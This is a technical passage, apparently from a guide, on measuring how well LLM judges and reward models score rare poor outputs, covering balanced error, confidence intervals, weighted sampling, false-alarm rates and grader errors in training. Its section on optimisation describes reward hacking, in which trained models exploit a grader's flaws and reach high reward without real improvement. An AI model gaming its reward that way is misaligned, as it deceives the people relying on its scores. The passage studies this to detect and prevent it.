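A remedy can halve a grader's error on rare poor outputs while barely changing its average error, so a test has to measure error on those outputs separately. Few developers publish both figures, but *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance Seed's report on a code-writing model, gives both. To filter training data, the team added a scoring head to a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and trained it with squared error on 222,066 code files that another model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, had scored from 0 to 10.

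On 1,178 test files, the scorer's mean absolute error was 0.91 points. When the team calculated the error separately for each of the 11 true scores and averaged the results, the figure was 1.37. The scorer therefore tends to do worse on rare scores, though the two averages don't show which ones.

Errors on the worst files matter most here, because the team used the scorer to discard roughly the worst 10 percent. They found that it struggled with files that deserve a 0, such as data files and automatically generated code. Even the second average, 1.37, could include a large error on those files. It would be the same if the scorer were off by about 4 points on them and by 1.1 points on files at each of the other ten scores. The team took both averages as evidence that the scorer is reliable, but neither measures how many bad files it keeps.

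### What each measure can answer

Per-score error, used earlier to compare judges, can be written for a true score k as

e_k = (1/n_k) Σ (sᵢ − k), summed over the n_k outputs whose true score is k

Replacing sᵢ − k with |sᵢ − k| gives the absolute error at each score, and *Seed-Coder*'s 1.37 is the average of those errors, with each score weighted equally.

Recall is the share of poor outputs that the grader flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are poor. Both depend on the cut-off for flagging, and precision also depends on how common poor outputs are. Rank correlation compares only the order of the outputs, not the scores themselves.

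| Measure | Question it answers | Changes if every score drops by the same amount? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-score error | How far off are the scores of outputs that deserve a 0, or a 1? | Yes |
| Equal-weight average of absolute errors | How accurate is the grader across the whole scale? | Yes |
| Recall at a fixed cut-off | What share of poor outputs does the system catch as it stands? | Yes |
| Precision at a fixed cut-off | What share of the flagged outputs deserve to be flagged? | Yes |
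| Recall at a fixed number of flags | How well does the grader separate poor outputs from the rest? | No |
| Rank correlation | How well does the grader order outputs in general? | No |

The last column matters because a remedy that only lowers every score will improve recall at a fixed cut-off. Comparing two graders when each flags the same number of outputs, such as 500, removes that advantage. Rank correlation also removes it, but poor outputs have little effect on the result. If 5 percent of outputs are poor, fewer than 10 percent of pairs contain one poor and one acceptable output. The share of those pairs that the grader ranks correctly is a better measure.

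*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of measure can change which judge scores better. Two judges checked the same 1,000 outputs, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable outputs, while the second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (90 percent versus 85) and a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

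Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because it has the higher balanced accuracy, 81 percent compared with 75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable outputs accepted. The researchers are interested in using judges to compare models, and an imperfect judge makes the difference between two models look smaller than it is. In the earlier example of feedback on student programs, the measured difference was 0.21 times the true one. This multiplier is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy always preserves more of the true difference.

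Balanced accuracy gives violations and acceptable outputs equal weight, and acceptable outputs were 11 times as common, so one missed violation counts as much as 11 false alarms. The first judge finds 16 more violations than the second but raises 64 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who knows how much worse a miss is can use that ratio instead. The two judges also differ less than their balanced accuracy suggests. By the bell-curve measure, they separate violations from acceptable outputs by 1.8 and 1.6 standard deviations, which means that much of the gap in balanced accuracy comes from where each sets its cut-off.

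### Flaws in the common, medium and rare split

Researchers working with skewed numeric targets usually report separate errors for common, intermediate and rare values, as in the age-estimation results earlier. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) find several faults with this practice.

The usual boundaries for separating rare values from common ones, 20 and 100 training examples, come from image classification. With a continuous target, the number of examples at a value depends on how finely the researcher divides the range. In some datasets, one of the resulting groups is empty. In one task, estimating a battery's charge, every value counted as common, so the split gave no figure for rare values.

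Samples can also be unevenly spread within a group. For PM2.5, a measure of fine dust in the air, the rare group runs from about 300 to 1,000, but most of its samples lie near the lower end. The average error in that group was 160. When Puetz and colleagues weighted every part of the range equally, the error was 185, higher than in the group that was supposed to be the hardest.

Three separate errors also give no rule for choosing the best predictor. Puetz and colleagues show this with four invented predictors whose errors follow a fixed formula. The table gives each predictor's error at the training mean and at a distance of 40 percent of the range from it. The two averages are for a simplified test set that contains only those two values.

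| Predictor | Error at the mean | Error far from the mean | Average, 95% at the mean | Average, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on rare values | 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| Good everywhere | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| Mediocre everywhere | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.52 | 2.65 |
| Specialist in rare values | 10.5 | 1.0 | 10.02 | 5.75 |

On the skewed test set, the predictor that fails on rare values narrowly beats the one that is good everywhere. Averaging the three group errors can also give a misleading ranking. In Puetz and colleagues' example, the specialist has a lower average error than the mediocre predictor, 2.13 compared with 2.88, although it is far worse on the most common values.

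They then varied the test set from evenly spread to tightly concentrated. Ranking the predictors by mean absolute error gave three different orders, while ranking them by an equal-weight error gave the same order throughout.

### Balanced error and its limits

Puetz and colleagues recommend balanced mean absolute error, which divides the range into K bins of equal width, averages the error within each bin and then averages the bins:

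bMAE = (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_{i in bin k} |yᵢ − sᵢ|

For a grader with whole-number scores, each score is its own bin, so this is the same calculation as *Seed-Coder*'s. To allow comparison between datasets with different units, bMASE divides the result by the balanced error of a predictor that always gives the training median. A value below 1 is supposed to mean that the model beats a trivial guess.

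That threshold is too easy to meet when scores are skewed. Suppose that the median rating on a scale from 0 to 4 is 4. Always answering 4 gives a balanced error of 2, while always answering 2 gives 1.2, so a grader could get a bMASE of 0.6 without reading any outputs. bMASE should be reported with a ranking measure, because a grader can improve its bMASE just by moving its scores towards the middle of the scale.

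Puetz and colleagues tested six remedies on nine tasks that estimate a quantity from sensor readings, such as heart rate or air pollution. They trained every version ten times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights, the order of the data and the validation split. On PM10, a coarser kind of dust, plain training had an ordinary error of 55 and a balanced error of 242. The table gives the bMASE averaged over the nine tasks, where lower is better:

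| Method | Average bMASE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| UVote (several scoring heads on one backbone) | 0.173 | 0.166–0.182 |
| Label distribution smoothing (LDS) | 0.200 | 0.177–0.223 |
| Square-root weights | 0.208 | 0.183–0.241 |
| Focal-L1 (extra weight on large errors) | 0.214 | 0.194–0.233 |
| Plain training | 0.216 | 0.190–0.242 |
| ConR (extra loss on the features) | 0.234 | 0.191–0.282 |
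| RnC (features first, then a linear head) | 0.331 | 0.253–0.407 |

The ranking of the remedies changes from task to task. UVote came first on four tasks, LDS on three, Focal-L1 on one and plain training on one. Only UVote's interval is entirely below that of plain training, so the evidence for the next three remedies is weak.

RnC, the closest of the six to two-stage training, came last, mostly because of two tasks. Its error was 11 times that of plain training on battery charge, where the target values are hardly skewed, and three times as high on one of the vehicle tasks. Over the other seven tasks, its error was only about 4 percent higher. Puetz and colleagues describe no rebalancing in RnC's second stage, so the result is weak evidence about combining the two remedies.

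The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of remedies. All the versions in the table started from training with absolute error, which teaches a model to predict the median of the likely values instead of the mean. In an appendix, Puetz and colleagues report the same network trained with squared error and no remedy. Its average bMASE was 0.174, almost the same as UVote's. They attribute the difference from the plain version in the table to the loss. A developer who had compared UVote only with the weaker baseline would have credited the extra scoring heads with a gain that changing the loss could also produce.

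Results on rare values also varied most between seeds. For plain training, the correlation between the number of test samples in a bin and the spread of its error across seeds ranged from −0.57 to −0.95, and the best remedies did not weaken this pattern. Some of the error may be impossible to remove. At the top of the PM10 range, similar inputs had readings that varied more than three times as much as those in the whole dataset.

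### Good correlation, poor choices

A grader that chooses among several answers to the same prompt needs another test. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept.

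Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21 percent of the possible improvement over a random pick. GPT-5 chose the best answer for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent by chance.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which made up 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts got good answers from every model, and others got weak ones. A judge can track these differences without identifying the best of four answers to the same prompt. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

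The dataset included a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. Adding these answers raised the correlation to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement to 67 percent, but the judge was no better at telling the original answers apart. Excluding ties, it got 98 percent of the comparisons with a deliberately bad answer right, and 68 percent of the others. A developer who fills a test set with obvious failures could make almost any grader look good at catching poor outputs.

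Correlation can also rise without changing which answers the judge selects. Landesberg fitted increasing calibration curves to the scores of five judges, which raised their overall correlations by about 23 percent on average. The quality of the selected answers hardly changed, because increasing curves don't reorder the answers.

These figures measure how well a judge finds the best answer, which is a different skill from avoiding the worst. A developer worried about poor outputs could count how often the judge picks a poor answer when an acceptable one was available. This count excludes prompts where every answer was poor, because no judge could have chosen well.

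### How many poor outputs are enough?

Suppose that a test set contains 30 poor outputs and the grader catches 21 of them. Its recall is 70 percent, but another 30 poor outputs might have given quite a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion p measured on n cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7, n = 30 and z = 1.96, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of poor outputs the grader catches runs from 52 to 83 percent. The grader might miss anywhere from about a sixth to about half of all poor outputs.

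The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with so few cases. If the grader caught all 30, that formula would give an interval from 100 to 100 percent, while the Wilson interval would run from 89 to 100. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results and found that even with 100 cases, the textbook formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

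Comparing two graders on the same outputs requires counting the cases where they disagree. If a remedy catches four poor outputs that the original grader missed, and still catches the 21 it had caught, the total rises to 25, an apparent improvement of 13 points. If the remedy made no real difference, four disagreements would still all go the same way one time in eight. It would take six gains and no losses to bring that chance below 5 percent.

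Outputs from the same prompt add less information than independent ones, because a grader may make the same mistake on several of them. Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook formula also fails on small sets of grouped questions, even with the usual correction for grouping.

Measuring a recall of about 70 percent to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 320 poor outputs. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, a random sample would need about 65,000 outputs to include that many.

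### Oversampling and weighting back

The alternative is to label more outputs where failures are likely, then correct for the oversampling by weighting each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents. The table shows an example with 100,000 live outputs and a budget of 1,000 human labels.

| Grader's verdict | Outputs | Labelled | Poor among the labelled | Weight | Estimated poor outputs |
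|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| Accepted | 98,000 | 500 | 5 | 196 | 980 |

The estimated recall is 600/1,580, or 38 percent. Without the weights it would seem to be 150/155, or 97 percent.

The recall estimate depends heavily on the five poor outputs among those the grader accepted. The 95 percent interval for that count corresponds to between about 420 and 2,270 missed failures, and so to a recall between 21 and 59 percent. The standard error of the recall is about 11 percentage points, only slightly better than the 12 points from a simple random sample of 1,000. Labelling extra flagged outputs mostly improves the estimate of precision.

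The recall estimate improves more if a second signal points to failures among the accepted outputs. Suppose another grader doubts 3,000 of them, including 800 of the 980 missed failures. If people label 300 flagged outputs, 300 doubtful ones and 400 of the rest, the standard error falls to about 6 points. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar benefit in a simulated classification task with a rare category. Recall estimates varied almost three times less when 60 cases were taken from each of ten groups and the results weighted than when cases were sampled at random. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) goes further by revising the sampling after each batch of labels.

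Which measures need the weights depends on how the outputs were sampled. If the developer samples by human score, for example by drawing 100 outputs from each rating in an existing dataset, precision and overall error need the weights, but recall and per-score error do not, because they are calculated within a true score. If the sampling depends on the grader's own scores, as in the table, all four measures need them. Weighting cannot correct a collection of failures that someone found by browsing, because nobody knows how likely each failure was to be included.

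Methods that reduce the number of human labels needed for other purposes may not help with poor outputs. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects a subset on which the judge agrees with other LLMs as much as it does on the full set, and people label only that subset. This reduced the error in estimating the judge's correlation with human raters by 18.7 percent compared with random selection. But a subset can reproduce the overall correlation and still contain almost no poor outputs.

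### A fair comparison

To test the two remedies, a developer needs five versions of the same grader:

| Version | Backbone | Scoring head |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Trained on the natural mix | Trained together with the backbone |
| Rebalancing alone | Trained on the rebalanced mix | Trained together with the backbone |
| Refitting alone | Frozen after joint training | Refitted on the natural mix |
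| Both remedies | Frozen after joint training | Refitted on the rebalanced mix |
| Calibration | Unchanged after joint training | Unchanged, with a line fitted to its scores on the rebalanced mix |

Comparing both remedies with refitting alone isolates the effect of rebalancing the head. Refitting alone should change little, because joint training has already fitted the head to the same mix. If it helps, joint training probably stopped too early or overfitted. Comparing both remedies with rebalancing alone tests whether the backbone learns better features from the natural mix. The calibrated version is included because a line fitted to the scores can sometimes match a refitted head, as explained earlier.

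All five versions should draw on the same rated outputs, but this is hard to arrange. A backbone may have memorised the poor outputs in its training data, which makes their features look easier to separate than those of new failures. Refitting the head on outputs the backbone has never seen avoids this problem. But if the developer holds back 10 of 30 poor outputs for the head, joint training must also be able to use those 10, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of extra data.

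Each version also needs to be tuned with the same effort. Puetz and colleagues chose each remedy's settings by its balanced error on validation data, while plain training had no settings to tune. They also kept the model from the stage of training with the lowest ordinary error, which favours common values. A developer who cares about poor outputs should use balanced error to choose both the settings and the stage of training, on data separate from the final test.

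Several seeds are necessary because the results on poor outputs vary so much between runs. If the error on them has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, the difference between two versions with five runs each has a standard error of about 0.19, so a gain of less than about 0.4 points could be due to chance. More seeds don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on few poor outputs, which is the same for ten runs as for five if they all use the same 30 outputs.

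Finally, the test should include kinds of failure that were absent from training. One of Juraska and colleagues' translation graders was trained on empty translations but did not learn from them to mark down repeated text. With six known kinds of failure, a developer can train on five, test on the sixth and repeat this for each kind. Some kinds are harder to detect than others, so each result should be compared with that of a grader whose training included the kind being tested. If rebalancing raises recall on the familiar kinds but not on the one left out, the grader has learned to recognise particular failures and will need new examples whenever the model it grades starts to fail in a new way.

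## When does a rebalanced grader still fail in use?

A grader that does well on rare poor outputs may still fail in practice. Most of its flags may be false alarms, a model trained against it may produce failures that are new to the grader, and some uses depend more on high scores than on low ones.

### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of poor outputs and flags 5 percent of good ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 live outputs are poor, it flags 90 of the 100 poor outputs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15 percent, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of good and poor outputs, about 95 percent of the same grader's flags would be correct.

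In general, the share of correct flags is

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

where π is the base rate, d is the share of poor outputs that the grader flags, and f is the share of good outputs that it flags. For half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 percent, f would have to fall from 5 to 0.9 percent.

Rebalancing tends to push f in the other direction. In the earlier worked example, the balanced grader flagged 84 percent of poor outputs and 16 percent of good ones. If 1 percent of outputs were poor, only 5 percent of its flags would be correct. The grader trained on the natural mix would catch 32 of the 100 poor outputs, but 32 percent of its flags would be correct.

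*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each of its LLM judges looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and returns pass or fail. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second judge re-examined those failures and disagreed with 94 percent of them.

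The team changed 21 of the judges in three ways:

- Most judges now run up to five times on the same output, and the output fails only if every run fails it.
- The team chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure.
- Softer rubrics reserve a fail for clear and serious cases. The old rubric for excessive praise failed an answer with three praising phrases close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

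On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the original judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6 percent) were correct. The new versions raised 88, of which 43 (49 percent) were correct. Each set of judges gave about 52,000 verdicts, so false alarms fell from 7.6 percent of verdicts to 0.09 percent. Real failures were so rare that even this rate produced about one false alarm for every correct flag.

Accuracy also differed greatly between judges, which the average doesn't show. Two judges that look for malformed or cut-off answers raised 30 of the 43 correct flags and no false alarms. Only 13 of the 58 flags from the other 19 judges were correct. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team refined the judges on the same cases and checked the flags differently before and after the refinement.

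Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but they think the rubrics mattered most. For three judges, going from one run to three cut the number of flags by only about 40 percent, as would happen if a flagged output had a 77 percent chance of failing each further run. Repeated runs remove random errors, but a judge that consistently misreads an output will fail it every time.

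### Did the quieter judges still catch severe failures?

To check this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, 12 to 79 for each judge. In one, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the AI comments only on the writing. The original judges each caught 73 to 100 percent of their cases, and the new versions caught every case.

These results provide little evidence about accuracy on ordinary failures. People reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones, and the team required several LLM judges to agree that the answer was a failure. For the most serious categories, the team accepted only settings that caught every case, so the chosen settings had to have perfect results. Even on severe failures, catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5 percent.

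A rule that fails an output only when every run agrees is most likely to miss less obvious flaws. If each run has an independent 80 percent chance of failing a poor output, all five runs will fail it only 33 percent of the time. MagicSchool records split verdicts for lower-priority review, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be unsuitable for real-time moderation.

### New failures under optimisation

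When a grader supplies the reward for training another model, the outputs it sees change in response to its mistakes. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best possible solution then gives an output y the probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the original probability, r is the grader's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that earns a score of 1, while all other outputs score 0.5. With β = 0.1, the flaw would appear in 13 percent of the trained model's outputs. With β = 0.05, it would appear in 96 percent.

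A test set of 1,000 outputs from the original model would contain about one example of this flaw. Rebalancing can't give extra weight to a failure that is missing from the data, and it won't help if the raters also missed the flaw.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured this by comparing a training judge's score with a quality measure that used neither that judge nor its rubrics. A gap between the two opened late in training, which the paper treats as a sign that the model was exploiting the judge. The training score alone would not have revealed it. As a remedy, the paper proposes dropping a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for the model to score well by following a simple template.

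*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates how much the grader contributes to such a gap. It rescored the same outputs on the same rubrics with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a criterion as met only when all three judged it met. This makes the reference stricter than a typical judge, so some gap would exist even without optimisation. If each judge independently accepted 90 percent of the criteria that an answer met, all three would accept only 73 percent. Growth in the gap during training is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the size of the gap.

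Errors can also grow when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several answers. *APLOT* (2025) did this on 300 prompts unlike the reward models' training data, and judged the chosen answers with a larger reward model. For several of the reward models, quality levelled off or declined once the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original distribution, exceeded 2. That corresponds to choosing the best of about 19 answers, using the usual formula log N − (N − 1)/N.

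The same problem affects process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models trained on these scores reached nearly perfect rewards while their true accuracy stagnated. Part of the increase in reward came from changes in style.

One remedy is to look for new failures before the trained model finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a second language model learns to write answers that the target reward model scores highly but another reward model scores very low. The method keeps only answers on which the two reward models disagree much more than on ordinary answers. Adding these answers to the training data as poor examples covers new kinds of failure instead of repeating old ones, but the search can't find an error that both reward models share. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking a reward model's highest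 scores before deployment, which also requires independently verified answers.

### Which scoring errors do harm in training?

An inflated score does not always harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods generally make an output more likely if its score is above the model's current average, and less likely if it is below. If the average is 2.9 and an output that deserves a 0 scores 1.4, training will still tend to make that output less likely, so lowering its score to 0.9 makes little difference.

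Grading errors are harmful when they give a poor output an above-average score. If a poor output outscores the best ones, the model being trained can learn to produce it. A middling score can also slow training, because the model may settle on a poor output it already produces often before it discovers a better one.

Shifting or stretching all the scores cannot stop poor outputs from scoring above the average. If every score falls by 0.7 points, the average also falls by 0.7, so the same poor outputs remain above it. A new scoring head can help only if it changes the order of the outputs or the relative distances between their scores.

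Shang and colleagues also prove that scoring errors have little effect if they involve only outputs that the original model rarely produces. This guarantee covers a limited period of training, and the longer that period, the rarer the outputs must be. It doesn't contradict the example of the flaw that spreads from one output in 1,000, because that example shows where training would end up if it ran until it reached the best possible solution.

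Their proofs use a simplified model with a single prompt and exact updates, but an experiment with a real language model supports the point about middling scores. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half marks for following either could lead the model to learn only the easy one. It could learn both when only answers that followed both were rewarded.

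The researchers also trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers and the improvement in the language models it trained never exceeded 0.4, and was sometimes negative. Accuracy usually predicted the improvement better when the researchers ignored ranking errors in which the worse answer scored below the model's average. Another reward model provided the "true" quality scores in these tests, so the results also depend on its errors.

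### When the top of the scale matters more

A grader can score every poor output correctly and still be a bad training signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that reinforcement learning depends mainly on telling excellent answers from very good ones. They start from the formula for p(y) above, in which a score's influence grows exponentially with its size.

They assume that the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. They also assume that the grader's scores have the same even spread, that its score depends only on true quality, and that training reaches the best possible solution. The trained model's average quality is then

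∫₀¹ q(u) exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

where q(u) is the true quality of answers with score u. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores supplies 63 percent of the trained model's answers, and the bottom tenth supplies less than 0.01 percent. Mixing up the order within the bottom tenth therefore makes almost no difference.

But the argument does not show that errors on poor outputs are harmless, because accuracy among the top scores includes keeping poor outputs out of them. Zhang and colleagues model a grader that reverses the order of the worst answers only among themselves, so none of them gets a high score. If the grader instead swapped the scores of the worst 1 percent and the best 1 percent, the worst 1 percent would make up about 9.5 percent of the trained model's answers with β = 0.1, and 63 percent with β = 0.01.

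Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics written by GPT-4.1. They took high-reward pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from its weaker base version, then measured how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preference. They refined the rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished two strong answers. The last column shows how often a model trained with each set of rubrics beat Qwen3-8B on health questions.

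| Rubrics | Agreement, high-reward pairs | Agreement, low-reward pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of very good answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs of very good answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four more diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

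Ties counted as wrong, so the 40.3 percent does not mean that the initial rubrics did worse than a coin toss. If a third of the pairs had tied, the rubrics would have been right on about 60 percent of the others. Two strong answers can easily meet all the same criteria, so the low figure may come more from ties than from rubrics scoring the worse answer higher.

The second and third rows best support the argument. Refining the rubrics with very good answers instead of good ones raised agreement on high-reward pairs, lowered it slightly on low-reward pairs, and produced a better model. The last two rows support the argument less well, since the best model came from rubrics with slightly lower agreement on high-reward pairs. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the same model.

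Accuracy on low scores still matters more when a grader is used to reject outputs. In monitoring, a poor output that scores 3 instead of 0 may escape review, whereas confusing a 3 with a 4 changes nothing if both pass. The same applies to removing the worst examples from training data or blocking unsafe answers before users see them. Average quality is also the wrong goal when one terrible answer, such as a dangerous medical recommendation, does more harm than many slightly better answers do good.

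### Remedies that leave the grader unchanged

A developer can often improve a system without retraining its grader. The table compares three ways to do this. It illustrates the first with the balanced grader from the worked example, and the other two with Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs.

| Remedy | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the cut-off | At a base rate of 1 percent, correct flags rise from 5 to 50 percent, but poor outputs caught fall from 84 to 18 percent | Numeric scores and labelled outputs from live use |
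| Minority veto | Catches 30.9 percent of invalid outputs, compared with 19.2 percent for a majority vote | Several judges and labels for choosing the number of votes |
| Correcting for known error rates | Estimates the share of valid outputs to within 1.2 points on average | Human labels and error rates that stay the same across models |

Moving the cut-off is the easiest option. In the worked example, the developer would lower it from 2.5 to about 1.07. The balanced grader would then flag about 18 poor outputs and 18 good ones, which saves reviewers' time but misses 82 of the 100 poor outputs. The best cut-off depends on the base rate, so the developer has to check it again when the live outputs change.

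Judges that return only pass or fail have no numeric cut-off, but a developer can change the number of votes needed to reject an output. MagicSchool rejects an output only if every run agrees, because its main problem is false alarms. Jain and colleagues' main problem was missed bad outputs, so they let any four of their 14 judges reject an output. Their judges were also different models, whose mistakes may overlap less than those of one model run repeatedly.

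The veto still accepted 95.5 percent of valid outputs. It would flag about 140 of the 453 invalid outputs and 250 of the 5,520 valid ones, so 36 percent of its flags would be correct. If only 1 percent of outputs were invalid, that would drop to about 6 percent. Any voting rule is also limited here because all 14 judges missed the same 26 percent of invalid outputs.

Correcting for a judge's error rates can improve the estimate of how many outputs are poor, but it doesn't identify which ones. The raw share of outputs that a judge accepts can be misleading, as in the earlier example of feedback on student programs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that an exact correction exists if the developer knows the judge's error rates.

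The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for LLM judges. For poor outputs, it is

estimated base rate = (p − f) / (d − f)

where p is the share of all outputs that the grader flags. In the first example of this section, p is 5.85 percent, so the formula gives 0.85/85, or exactly 1 percent.

The base rate estimate is very sensitive to f when failures are rare. If the true f is 5 percent, an estimate of 4 percent would give a base rate of 2.2 percent, and an estimate of 6 percent would give a negative one. Measuring f to within half a point takes about 7,300 labelled good outputs, and the remaining error in f alone would still leave the base rate uncertain by about 0.6 points. Counting the poor outputs in a random sample of 7,300 would measure the base rate to within about 0.23 points.

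The correction saves labels only if the developer can reuse the same error rates, for example to evaluate several models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing them can make a comparison between models much less accurate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen, and correcting its verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points.

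The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, so no single set of error rates suited both models. Dividing by d − f, which was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, then magnified the mismatch.

Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points that did not include the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

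Jain and colleagues also assume that each judge's error rates are the same for every model. They estimate those rates together with each model's share of valid outputs, using human labels on outputs from some of the models. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labelled outputs from five models, the error on a sixth averaged 1.2 points. They compare this average with 2.8 points for the minority veto, but 2.8 is the veto's largest error across six models, so the real advantage may be smaller. Labelling the five models' outputs took about 200 hours of human work.

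A developer with few human labels can restrict each of the judge's estimated error rates to a range that is plausible given those labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, where they combine a small human-labelled sample with a much larger sample labelled only by the judge. For example, if the judge caught nine of ten known failures, its detection rate would have to lie between about 71 and 94 percent.

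This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and using separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce. Both samples have to come from the same model, so the developer needs new human labels whenever the model changes.
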